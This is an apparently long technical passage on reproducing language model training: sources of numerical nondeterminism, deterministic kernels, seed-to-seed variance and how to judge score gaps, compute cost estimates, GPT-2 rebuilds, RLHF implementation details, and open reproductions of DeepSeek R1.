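Other differences appear only when the set-up changes. Software libraries contain several kernels (small GPU programs) for the same operation and use different ones for different input sizes. These kernels may split a sum differently, and a library update can add new ones. Under tensor parallelism, which SmolLM3 used, the total can also depend on the number of GPUs, because each GPU rounds its own partial sum before the GPUs combine them.

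*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences between types of chip. Some programs round once when computing *a* × *b* + *c*, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

Long runs also stop and restart, and the program may not resume from exactly the same state. The hardware can change too, as when Marin 32B's training continued on three groups of chips instead of four.

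Each rounding difference is tiny, but the differences grow because every update starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) describes experiments on language models whose weights take only two values. Even with the seed and the order of random draws fixed, stable reruns of one configuration differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats (the unit used when loss is calculated with natural logarithms). In a less stable set-up, rounding could determine whether training stalled.

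### Making a run repeat bit for bit

Fixing the seed adds almost no overhead, but it controls only the random choices. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal, and one that slows training. Most training software has a deterministic mode for this. Donaghy and colleagues point out that such a mode makes a computation repeatable on one machine but doesn't make it match on a different type of chip.

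To repeat a training run exactly, the numbers in every sum must be added in the same order. DeepSeek's engineers gave each GPU core its own buffer for the attention gradients, and their program then adds the buffers in a set order. Random numbers must not depend on timing either. An ordinary generator has an internal state that changes with every draw, so the numbers each core gets depend on which core draws first. A stateless generator computes the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so it gives the same number on any device.

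The data order should also not depend on the number of GPUs. Marin's newer shuffle achieves this by computing the order from a key. Donaghy's team at Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on a single numbered sequence of texts. In the main phase, each update used 288 small batches, six on each of 48 GPUs. With eight GPUs, each would process 36 batches, and the update would cover the same text. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the order independent of the number of GPUs in another training program, as long as the data recipe stays fixed.

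To resume a training run exactly, a program has to save its position in the data as well as the weights and optimizer state. Open-1B's checkpoints must include the number of documents used from each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over from the last document.

Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023), in *Levanter*, announced a training program with a guarantee of "bitwise determinism, even in the face of preemption and restarts from checkpoints". Preemption means that a cloud provider takes back the machines during a run. The guarantee applies to the same code, configuration and data, and relies partly on the deterministic random number generators in JAX, the underlying numerical library. An identical run may also require the same type and number of chips and the same library versions, since changing any of these can change the order of additions.

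Gensyn went further and made Open-1B's arithmetic match on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. An outsider can replay any update on one device and compare the result with a published hash. The replay program works through each of the 48 GPUs' share of the update in turn, then adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. Replaying the whole run would take one machine too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different updates. Together they could show that the run used no undisclosed data, but they would have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary library to make the arithmetic match.

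This kind of exactness makes training much slower. On 48 H100 GPUs, Gensyn's program processed 217,500 tokens per second, while an ordinary PyTorch version of the model processed 1,136,000. To reach even that speed, the team trained with 8-bit numbers, and after 400 billion tokens the loss differed from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run by about 0.2 nats. That is ten times the largest gap between the stable reruns in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*. For most people who want a good model, exactness isn't worth these drawbacks, but an auditor may have no alternative.

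Repeatability slows training less when it is needed on only one type of hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, can lower throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Better scheduling made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. DeepSeek wrote its own deterministic kernels for pretraining, post-training and serving, and reports minimal overhead.

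Developers make training runs match bit for bit mainly to find bugs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues explain in *OpGuard* that loss and gradient size are too noisy to reveal many faults, because one wrong result gets lost among millions of operations. They compare runs bit by bit instead, and the first operation whose results differ is the place to start looking. But a bitwise match between two runs of the same program doesn't show that the program is correct, because a bug can repeat exactly, as SmolLM3's seed bug would have.

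### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Even a finished model can give different answers to the same question. Random sampling is the usual reason, but variation remains at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token. Horace He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

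Horace He found that the kernels involved give the same result every time for the same input, so atomic addition, which many people had blamed, does not explain the variation. The server processes requests in batches, so the input includes other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects how the kernels divide their sums. The variation looks random to users because they can't see how busy the server is.

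The fix is to make every kernel batch-invariant, so that the order of additions for one request never depends on other requests. For normalisation, one core computes each token's whole sum. For matrix multiplication, the server uses the same kernel setting for all sizes. Attention is harder, because a long conversation has to be divided among cores to keep them busy. He fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

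In a speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds, He's first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal, because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and outputs vary because the server switches between them as the load changes. Detent nearly removes the slowdown by fixing only the few values that control this choice, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time.

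The variation can affect test results. When Xin and colleagues changed only the server's load, the model's answers changed on 33 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

### Why reinforcement learning is sensitive to this

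Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs. A fast server generates the model's attempts at a task, and a separate trainer updates the weights. Both compute the probability of every token. They have the same weights, so the probabilities should be equal, but the programs divide their sums differently. The mismatch for one token is

δ = log *p*(trainer) − log *p*(server)

The mismatches add up over a response. The server more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, so δ tends to be negative. If δ averaged −0.001, the trainer would give a 4,000-token response a probability about 55 (e⁴) times lower than the server would. The trainer would then be learning from text that its own version of the model would rarely write.

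Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 300 steps. With ordinary software, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent. A standard correction, which reweights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, up to a limit, delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. When the probabilities were identical, the model improved throughout. These are single runs, but He and Xin's team also saw training collapse with mismatched programs and stay stable with matched ones. In He's experiment, a correction alone prevented the collapse, so not every project needs an exact match.

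Reducing the mismatch gradually doesn't work well. When Zhu's team started from matched programs and restored the ordinary version of a single operation, such as adding results across GPUs, more than 90 percent of the mismatch returned in most cases.

Earlier exact methods made both programs add numbers in the same order, which prevented each from using its fastest arrangement and could reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent. Zhu and colleagues instead avoid additions whose result depends on order. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, the program converts partial results to integers, which give the same total in any order. Training steps then take 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as normal. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's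 similar remedy for its own chips, called TPUs.

Matching the two programs does not make the whole training run repeatable. Zhu's guarantee covers the probabilities but not all the gradients. Some gradients still depend on how the trainer divides long texts among GPUs, so two teams that divide the texts differently could finish with different weights.

### How much models vary when only the seed changes

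A team with different hardware or its own training program can't expect identical weights. It can try to show that its model is at least as close to the original as two runs of the original recipe would be to each other. In September 2026, Google engineers retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on TPUs with a different training program. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, judged the match by held-out tests as well as the loss curve.

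Comparing two training runs requires an estimate of how much runs ordinarily vary. Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues showed in 2021 that the sample of data, the initial weights and the choice of settings all markedly affect benchmark results. For language models, the largest public set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). They trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, for a total of ten runs per size. They changed only the seeds, which determine the initial weights and the contents of each batch.

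Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. To measure agreement, the team used Cohen's κ:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *e* is the share expected by chance. The value settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, *e* is 0.25, so two models would agree on only about 63 percent of the questions. A team that matches the original score may therefore have built a model that behaves differently.

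Two of the ten runs at the largest size had spikes in the loss and unusually low final accuracy. Statistics of their weights looked abnormal long before the scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict the outcome reliably. Someone who reproduces a recipe once and gets a bad model may have been unlucky.

Larger models vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the initial weights changed. Scores were relatively stable on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a short passage, so HellaSwag is a better benchmark for checking a rerun at this size.

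*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates two causes of variation in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model, with five runs for each case.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the effects of the initial seed and the data order were independent, changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that either change alone can cause most of the variation, though five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If so, publishing the data order without the initial seed does little to bring two runs closer together.

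Fine-tuning can be noisier still. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting "differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

### Judging a gap between two scores

If a recipe's score varies across seeds with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two independent runs has variance *s*² + *s*², so its standard deviation is *s*√2. With *s* = 0.5 points, that is 0.71 points. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of the differences between two runs of the same recipe are within 1.96 × 0.71, or about 1.4 points. When single runs of two recipes differ by less than that, the gap is weak evidence that one recipe is better.

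Averaging more runs of each recipe narrows the range. With *n* runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of *s*√(2/*n*), so five runs of each lower the limit from 1.4 to about 0.6 points. These limits assume that *s* is known. If a team estimates it from only five runs, the multiplier for comparing two further single runs rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the limit rises from 1.4 to about 2.0 points. The calculation also ignores failed runs like the two in PolyPythias, which occur more often than a normal distribution predicts.

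*ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each version, and found a difference larger than the variation between runs. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the first dataset beat the best run on the second. The paper's main results, which used single runs, showed a gap of 0.0140, about 14 percent larger than the 0.0123 gap between the averages.

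Using the same seeds for both recipes can reduce the noise in a comparison, because some of the variation affects both in the same way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds with and without a short first stage of training on artificial data. The models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 without that stage, and gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with it. The gains have a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, a third of the 0.36 expected if the runs were unrelated and both recipes varied as much as the baseline. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone who ran only one seed could have concluded that the extra stage was harmful.

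### What to record and what tolerance to state

The record should cover everything that can change the order of additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from trained models when the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and kernels, and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same. For a training run, the record also needs the seeds, the data order and a list of interruptions. It should include deterministic settings as well, because they can be spread across several programs. For example, vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells users who want a repeatable reinforcement learning run to remove FlashAttention-3, turn on deterministic modes in the server and the trainer, and set three environment variables.

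A small project can make its training runs easier to reproduce with few resources. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) lists the versions of all 129 installed packages, provides a hash of the data and reports training each model with three seeds. It does not claim bit-for-bit repeatability, because some of the GPU operations were not deterministic.

The second team should choose its tolerance before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to call whatever it gets a success.

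| Target | What the original team should record | Tolerance to state in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical run | Hardware, software versions, deterministic settings, seeds, data order, and hashes of several checkpoints | None: every hash must match |
| Similar loss curve | Loss on a fixed text at set updates, and the variation between seeds | A maximum gap at each of those updates |
| Similar scores | The score for every seed, not just the average or the best | A margin in points, and the number of runs |
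| Same conclusion | The difference between the methods for each seed | The smallest difference that would still support the claim |

For the loss curve, *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a standard deviation of 0.0082, estimated from five runs. The multiplier is therefore 2.78, and the limit on the difference between two further single runs is about 0.032. The standard deviation comes from a small model trained on only 200 million tokens, so a team with a larger model should measure its own, for instance from a few short runs.

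For scores, the team should base the margin on how large a difference would matter to users, then make enough runs to detect it. Suppose the margin is 1 point and *s* = 0.5. With one run of each recipe, the uncertainty in the difference is 1.4 points either way, so even identical scores can't show that the recipes agree to within 1 point. With five runs of each, the uncertainty is about 0.6 points, and an observed gap of up to 0.4 points would be small enough to show agreement within the margin.

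Often the original team has published only one run, so extra runs by the second team help less. If the second team trains the model *n* times, the standard deviation of the gap is *s*√(1 + 1/*n*). This never falls below *s*, so the uncertainty stays at about 1 point however large *n* is.

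## Rebuilding a model from an incomplete description

To match another team's loss curve or scores, a team needs the original data and settings, but most developers publish only some of these. The team has to guess the rest or find it by experiment. If its model then reaches the original score, this shows that its own recipe works, but not necessarily that the original developers used the same one.

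### A procedure

1. Choose a target number that the team can measure itself, and decide beforehand how close is close enough. OpenAI never released the training text of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, so people who rebuild it with nanoGPT, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use a public imitation called OpenWebText. According to Mintlify's *reproducing gpt2*, OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 has a loss of 3.11 on that text as released and about 2.85 after further training on it. The right target is 2.85, because the rebuilt model will have trained on OpenWebText too. A team that aimed for 3.11 would stop much too early.
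2. Estimate the compute, and add a generous allowance for trials. The SmolLM3 team spent 58 percent on top of its main run.
3. List what the developer has not disclosed. Released weights give away the layer sizes, and the tokenizer usually comes with them, but the data mixture and the learning rate leave no clear trace. Beside each gap, write the best guess and where it came from.
4. Reproduce a known baseline. The team can score the original weights with its own evaluation program, or train a well-documented model with its own training program. Until this works, a low score may say nothing about the recipe.
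5. Fill the gaps by ablation, starting from the most ordinary choice and changing one thing at a time in small runs. Gaps that could plausibly move the target number deserve most of the budget.
6. Compare whole curves, not just the endpoints. If the original program still runs, feed both programs the same inputs and compare them from the first update.
7. Publish the differences, including mistakes. Hugging Face's *gpt2 124m fineweb fp8 mojo*, the download page for a user's GPT-2 rebuild, links to an account of a silent bug, and the faulty weights are still in the page's history for anyone who wants to compare.

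### Estimating the compute

For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations. For a sparse model, *N* includes only the weights active for each token.

Marin 32B has about 32.5 billion weights, and its final version trained on 6.437 trillion tokens:

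6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (6.437 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the run takes roughly 880,000 GPU-hours, or 36 days on 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $1.8 million.

Both assumptions are debatable. Willison (2026), in *16 posts tagged “gpus”*, records that H100 rental had fallen from $8 to $2 an hour by October 2024, but Karpathy budgets $3 in 2026, which would raise the bill to $2.6 million. Ai2 needed about 977,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its utilisation was only about 30 percent of the peak, and at that rate the Marin run would take nearly 1.2 million GPU-hours. Luo and colleagues assume 70 percent utilisation for developers who report neither costs nor GPU-hours, so their figures for those models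 may be far too low.

The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with each other in the attention layers, which would add about 8 percent for Marin. It covers one successful run, without the discarded attempts, and Marin actually trained on Google's TPUs, so the result estimates what it would cost somebody to repeat the work, not what Marin paid.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights and trained on 10 billion tokens, the formula gives 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under the same assumptions, that takes 5.2 GPU-hours and costs about $10. Many people practise on GPT-2 because it takes so little computation to train. Marin 32B took about 170,000 times as much.

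### GPT-2: cheaper every year, and less like GPT-2

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 but not its training text or training code. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes Karpathy's instructions for rebuilding the smallest version with llm.c, about 4,000 lines of C and GPU code. The run used 10 billion tokens of FineWeb and eight A100 GPUs. By the formula, it reached about 55 percent of the chips' peak speed, so 40 percent is a cautious assumption for a small, well-tuned program on one machine.

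Karpathy then rebuilt the largest GPT-2 with the same program, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026, his newer project, nanochat, passed the largest GPT-2's score in about three hours, for $73. The times have since fallen further, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard* and, for the most recent entry, the software summary site RepoPilot.

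| Date | Model or target | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | 32 TPUs, 168 hours | About $43,000 |
| May 2024 | llm.c, smallest GPT-2 | 8 A100s, 90 minutes | $20 |
| July 2024 | llm.c, largest GPT-2 | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat, largest GPT-2's score | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 9 March 2026 | Same | 8 H100s, 1.80 hours | About $43 |
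| 14 March 2026 | Same | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | About $40 |

The last two costs assume the $24 an hour that Karpathy paid for eight GPUs in January. The first cost is less certain than it looks. It is the product of 32 chips, 168 hours and $8 per chip-hour. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy takes these figures from a 2019 Reddit thread and a model's download page, but Tom's Hardware treats the original training time as unknown.

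The later rows also measure something different, because Karpathy kept close to OpenAI's architecture with llm.c, while nanochat allows any method of reaching GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combined measure from 22 tests. The January model used a different optimizer, a different activation function, QK-Norm, a new way of encoding word positions and a dataset that did not exist in 2019. In March, after trials with three other datasets had made results worse, Karpathy switched to ClimbMix, an NVIDIA dataset, and the record training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. llm.c is the better choice for studying how GPT-2's recipe behaves, and nanochat for finding out what it costs today to train a model with GPT-2's abilities.

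In a related contest, people try to reach a fixed loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as possible, starting from the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the sources of the ideas in all 77 records. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest only 1.6. One late record involved a setting for the attention window that the compiled program had been silently ignoring. An AI agent found the problem, which contestants had missed during months of reading and reusing one another's code.

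A rebuilt model can match the original on one benchmark and differ on another. Hugging Face's *gpt2-124m-fineweb* is the download page for a small GPT-2 that a user trained on one gaming GPU for about $6. The model scores 29.7 percent on HellaSwag, against 29.6 for OpenAI's model, and has a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu, its training dataset. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, it scores 23 percent, against 33 for OpenAI's. Whether the reproduction counts as a success therefore depends on which benchmark was chosen as the target.

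Luck can also decide whether a model near a threshold passes it. Karpathy ran the first ClimbMix recipe seven times, and three of the models fell short of GPT-2's score. The average was only 0.0006 above that score, much less than the spread between runs. Five runs of the next recipe averaged 0.2690, which beat GPT-2 by a far more convincing margin.

### Two small details in learning from human feedback

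In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI published code for this in 2019, using an algorithm called PPO. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra set out to rebuild it in PyTorch for a 2023 post called *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. By then, the original code ran only on old software and part of the data had been lost. They matched OpenAI's learning curves on tasks such as writing in a positive tone, but only after tracking down many implementation details.

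PPO compares the probability of each token under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote the answer:

ρ = *p*(new) / *p*(old)

PPO's clipped objective ignores further gains once ρ, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, has moved more than 20 percent in the rewarded direction. This is meant to limit the size of each update. Huang's team found that updates were much larger in PyTorch than in OpenAI's program, although the settings were the same.

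The cause was the Adam optimizer. Like its variant AdamW, it moves each weight in proportion to *m*/√*v*, with a tiny constant ε added to the denominator. The running averages *m* and *v* start at zero, so Adam also corrects them for being too small at first. PyTorch adds ε after the correction, and OpenAI's version of TensorFlow adds it before. In terms of the corrected averages, the two steps are proportional to

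PyTorch: *m* / (√*v* + ε)  
TensorFlow: *m* / (√*v* + ε/√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

where *t* is the number of updates so far. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the constant in TensorFlow is effectively 32 times larger at the first update. Weights with very small gradients therefore move less at the start, and the difference fades as training goes on.

To measure the effect, the team recorded the text and rewards from OpenAI's program and gave the same inputs to its own.

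| Measure, early in training | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance between new and old model | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens beyond PPO's limit | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ρ | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

Substituting PyTorch's Adam made little difference to the final result with the smallest GPT-2, but with the largest it caused spikes in which the model moved much too far from its starting point. Someone who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the substitution was harmless.

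OpenAI's program also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which means it divided the model's raw scores by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. The program has to do the same division when it computes probabilities for PPO. If there are two possible tokens and their raw scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.81 with the division and 0.73 without it, so a program that omits the division trains on the wrong probabilities. When Huang's team left it out, the model drifted from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse. They called this an informal test and gave no figures, so the evidence is much weaker than for Adam.

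### What DeepSeek published about R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and rivalled OpenAI's o1, whose recipe was secret. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, six smaller models and an experimental model called R1-Zero. It also published a report that, in the words of Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, "outlined the key steps of their training recipe". The report omitted most of the settings, and DeepSeek did not release the training data or code.

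DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. The rewards came from simple rules, mainly whether the final answer was right. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

The algorithm, GRPO, works like PPO but decides differently which answers to encourage. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage

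*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r* is its reward. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of a wrong one −0.58. PPO normally needs a second network, the value model, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

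To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 on other subjects. It then went back to the pretrained model, fine-tuned it on all of these examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. The six smaller models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples.

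Readers of the report therefore knew the order and rough size of the stages, but had none of the examples and almost none of the questions. A longer version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gave many of the settings and the cost of the extra training, $294,000. By then, other teams had already had to find working settings themselves.

In an experiment that became important later, DeepSeek also applied R1-Zero's method to a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for over 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek never released it, so outsiders can compare their results only with its published scores, but other laboratories can afford to train a model of that size.

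### Open-R1: rebuilding the small models

Hugging Face started Open-R1 within days of R1's release. *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps: rebuild the small models by training on R1's answers, rebuild R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and train a base model into a finished reasoning model in several stages. The project announced in May 2025 that the first step was complete. Its news list has no such announcement for the other two steps.

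For step one, the team needed a substitute for the 800,000 examples. It asked R1 questions in mathematics, coding and science, checked the answers, and published 350,000 of them as a dataset called Mixture-of-Thoughts. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek had started from. That model can't handle texts as long as R1's reasoning, so before fine-tuning it, the team changed a setting that governs how it encodes position, as Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* describes.

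| Test | Open-R1's 7B model | DeepSeek's 7B model, scored by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's 7B model, scored by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

On AIME, Open-R1's model scored higher than DeepSeek's model did when Hugging Face tested it, but lower than the score DeepSeek reported. Hugging Face scored DeepSeek's model a second time and got 50.8 on AIME and 50.5 on GPQA, which differed from its first results by up to two points. DeepSeek had averaged between 4 and 64 answers per question but didn't state the number for each test, and AIME has only 30 questions. Open-R1's lower score on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to differences in measurement. Hugging Face regards its model as having replicated the original's reasoning, which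 is fair for three of the four tests.

Before this, the Open-R1 team had followed step four of the procedure above by scoring all six of DeepSeek's small models on the four tests. Most scores were within about two points of those DeepSeek reported. The largest gap was on AIME, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 instead of the reported 70.0. Without this check, the team could have mistaken a difference in scoring for a fault in its data.

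One mundane obstacle was the chat template of DeepSeek's small models, which already opens the reasoning block for the model. This can cause errors in a reward program that checks whether the model formatted its answer correctly, so Hugging Face tells users to replace the template before applying reinforcement learning.

Step one shows that R1's answers are good enough to train on and that DeepSeek's exact 800,000 examples were not essential. It doesn't show how to make R1, since the method needs a finished R1 to write the answers.

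### Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO: rebuilding the reinforcement learning

Two groups attempted the harder part in early 2025, both targeting DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment. Jingcheng Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University released Open-Reasoner-Zero, and Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua released DAPO. Both groups published their training code and data.

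| | DeepSeek's experiment | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Training questions | Undisclosed; mathematics, code and science | About 129,000, mostly mathematics | About 17,000 in mathematics |
| Algorithm | R1-Zero's method | PPO with a value model | GRPO with several changes |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 50 |
| Training steps | Over 10,000 | About a tenth as many | About half as many |

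Hu's team simplified the method by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, with no reward for formatting. It also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It went back to PPO with a value model, and chose settings under which a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's estimate at that point. Its model scored 92.2 on MATH-500 and 55.5 on GPQA Diamond, against DeepSeek's 91.6 and 55.0. More than half of the training questions came from a collection that Open-R1, an incomplete reproduction, had published that February.

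Yu's team began with plain GRPO and reached only 30 percent on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's score. The team then added changes one after another.

| Program | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper limit on ρ | 38 |
| + penalise excessive length gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

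If all 16 answers to a question are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improves, such questions take up more of each batch. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions that have both right and wrong answers.

The upper limit on ρ matters most for unlikely tokens. With the standard limit of 1.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1. The model soon stops sampling unusual continuations. Yu's team raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8.

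The change in weighting affects long answers. Ordinary GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore does little to discourage long rambling. An answer that the length limit cuts off in the middle of sound reasoning earns the same reward as a wrong one, so penalising it mostly adds noise.

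Each change was tested on top of the ones above it, and some of the smaller gains are no larger than the noise expected on 30 questions. The overall rise of 20 points is too large to be noise, and it shows that a capable team could follow DeepSeek's public description and still score far below the reported result. It does not show what DeepSeek did, because there is more than one way to close the gap. Hu's team reached the same level with none of DAPO's changes to clipping or sampling.

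### Gains that came from the base model

Many smaller projects also announced in 2025 that they had reproduced R1's improvement, often with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters or fewer and a single modest machine. *Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, cast doubt on what those gains meant. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when it was trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers worked almost as well as rewarding correct ones. Random or wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

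Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. Shao's team traced the effect to the limit on ρ. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average, but the limit holds back rare tokens (probability 0.01, for example) more than common ones (0.9). As a result, the model does more of what it already tended to do. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped reliably. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solved problems by writing Python code, and it was more accurate when it wrote code, even though nothing ran it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent.

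In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues found a less flattering explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 test questions during training. Given the first 60 percent of each question, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the questions this way on a test published after its release. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Nobody can check the training data directly because Qwen has not published it. This problem led Ai2 to build the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3.

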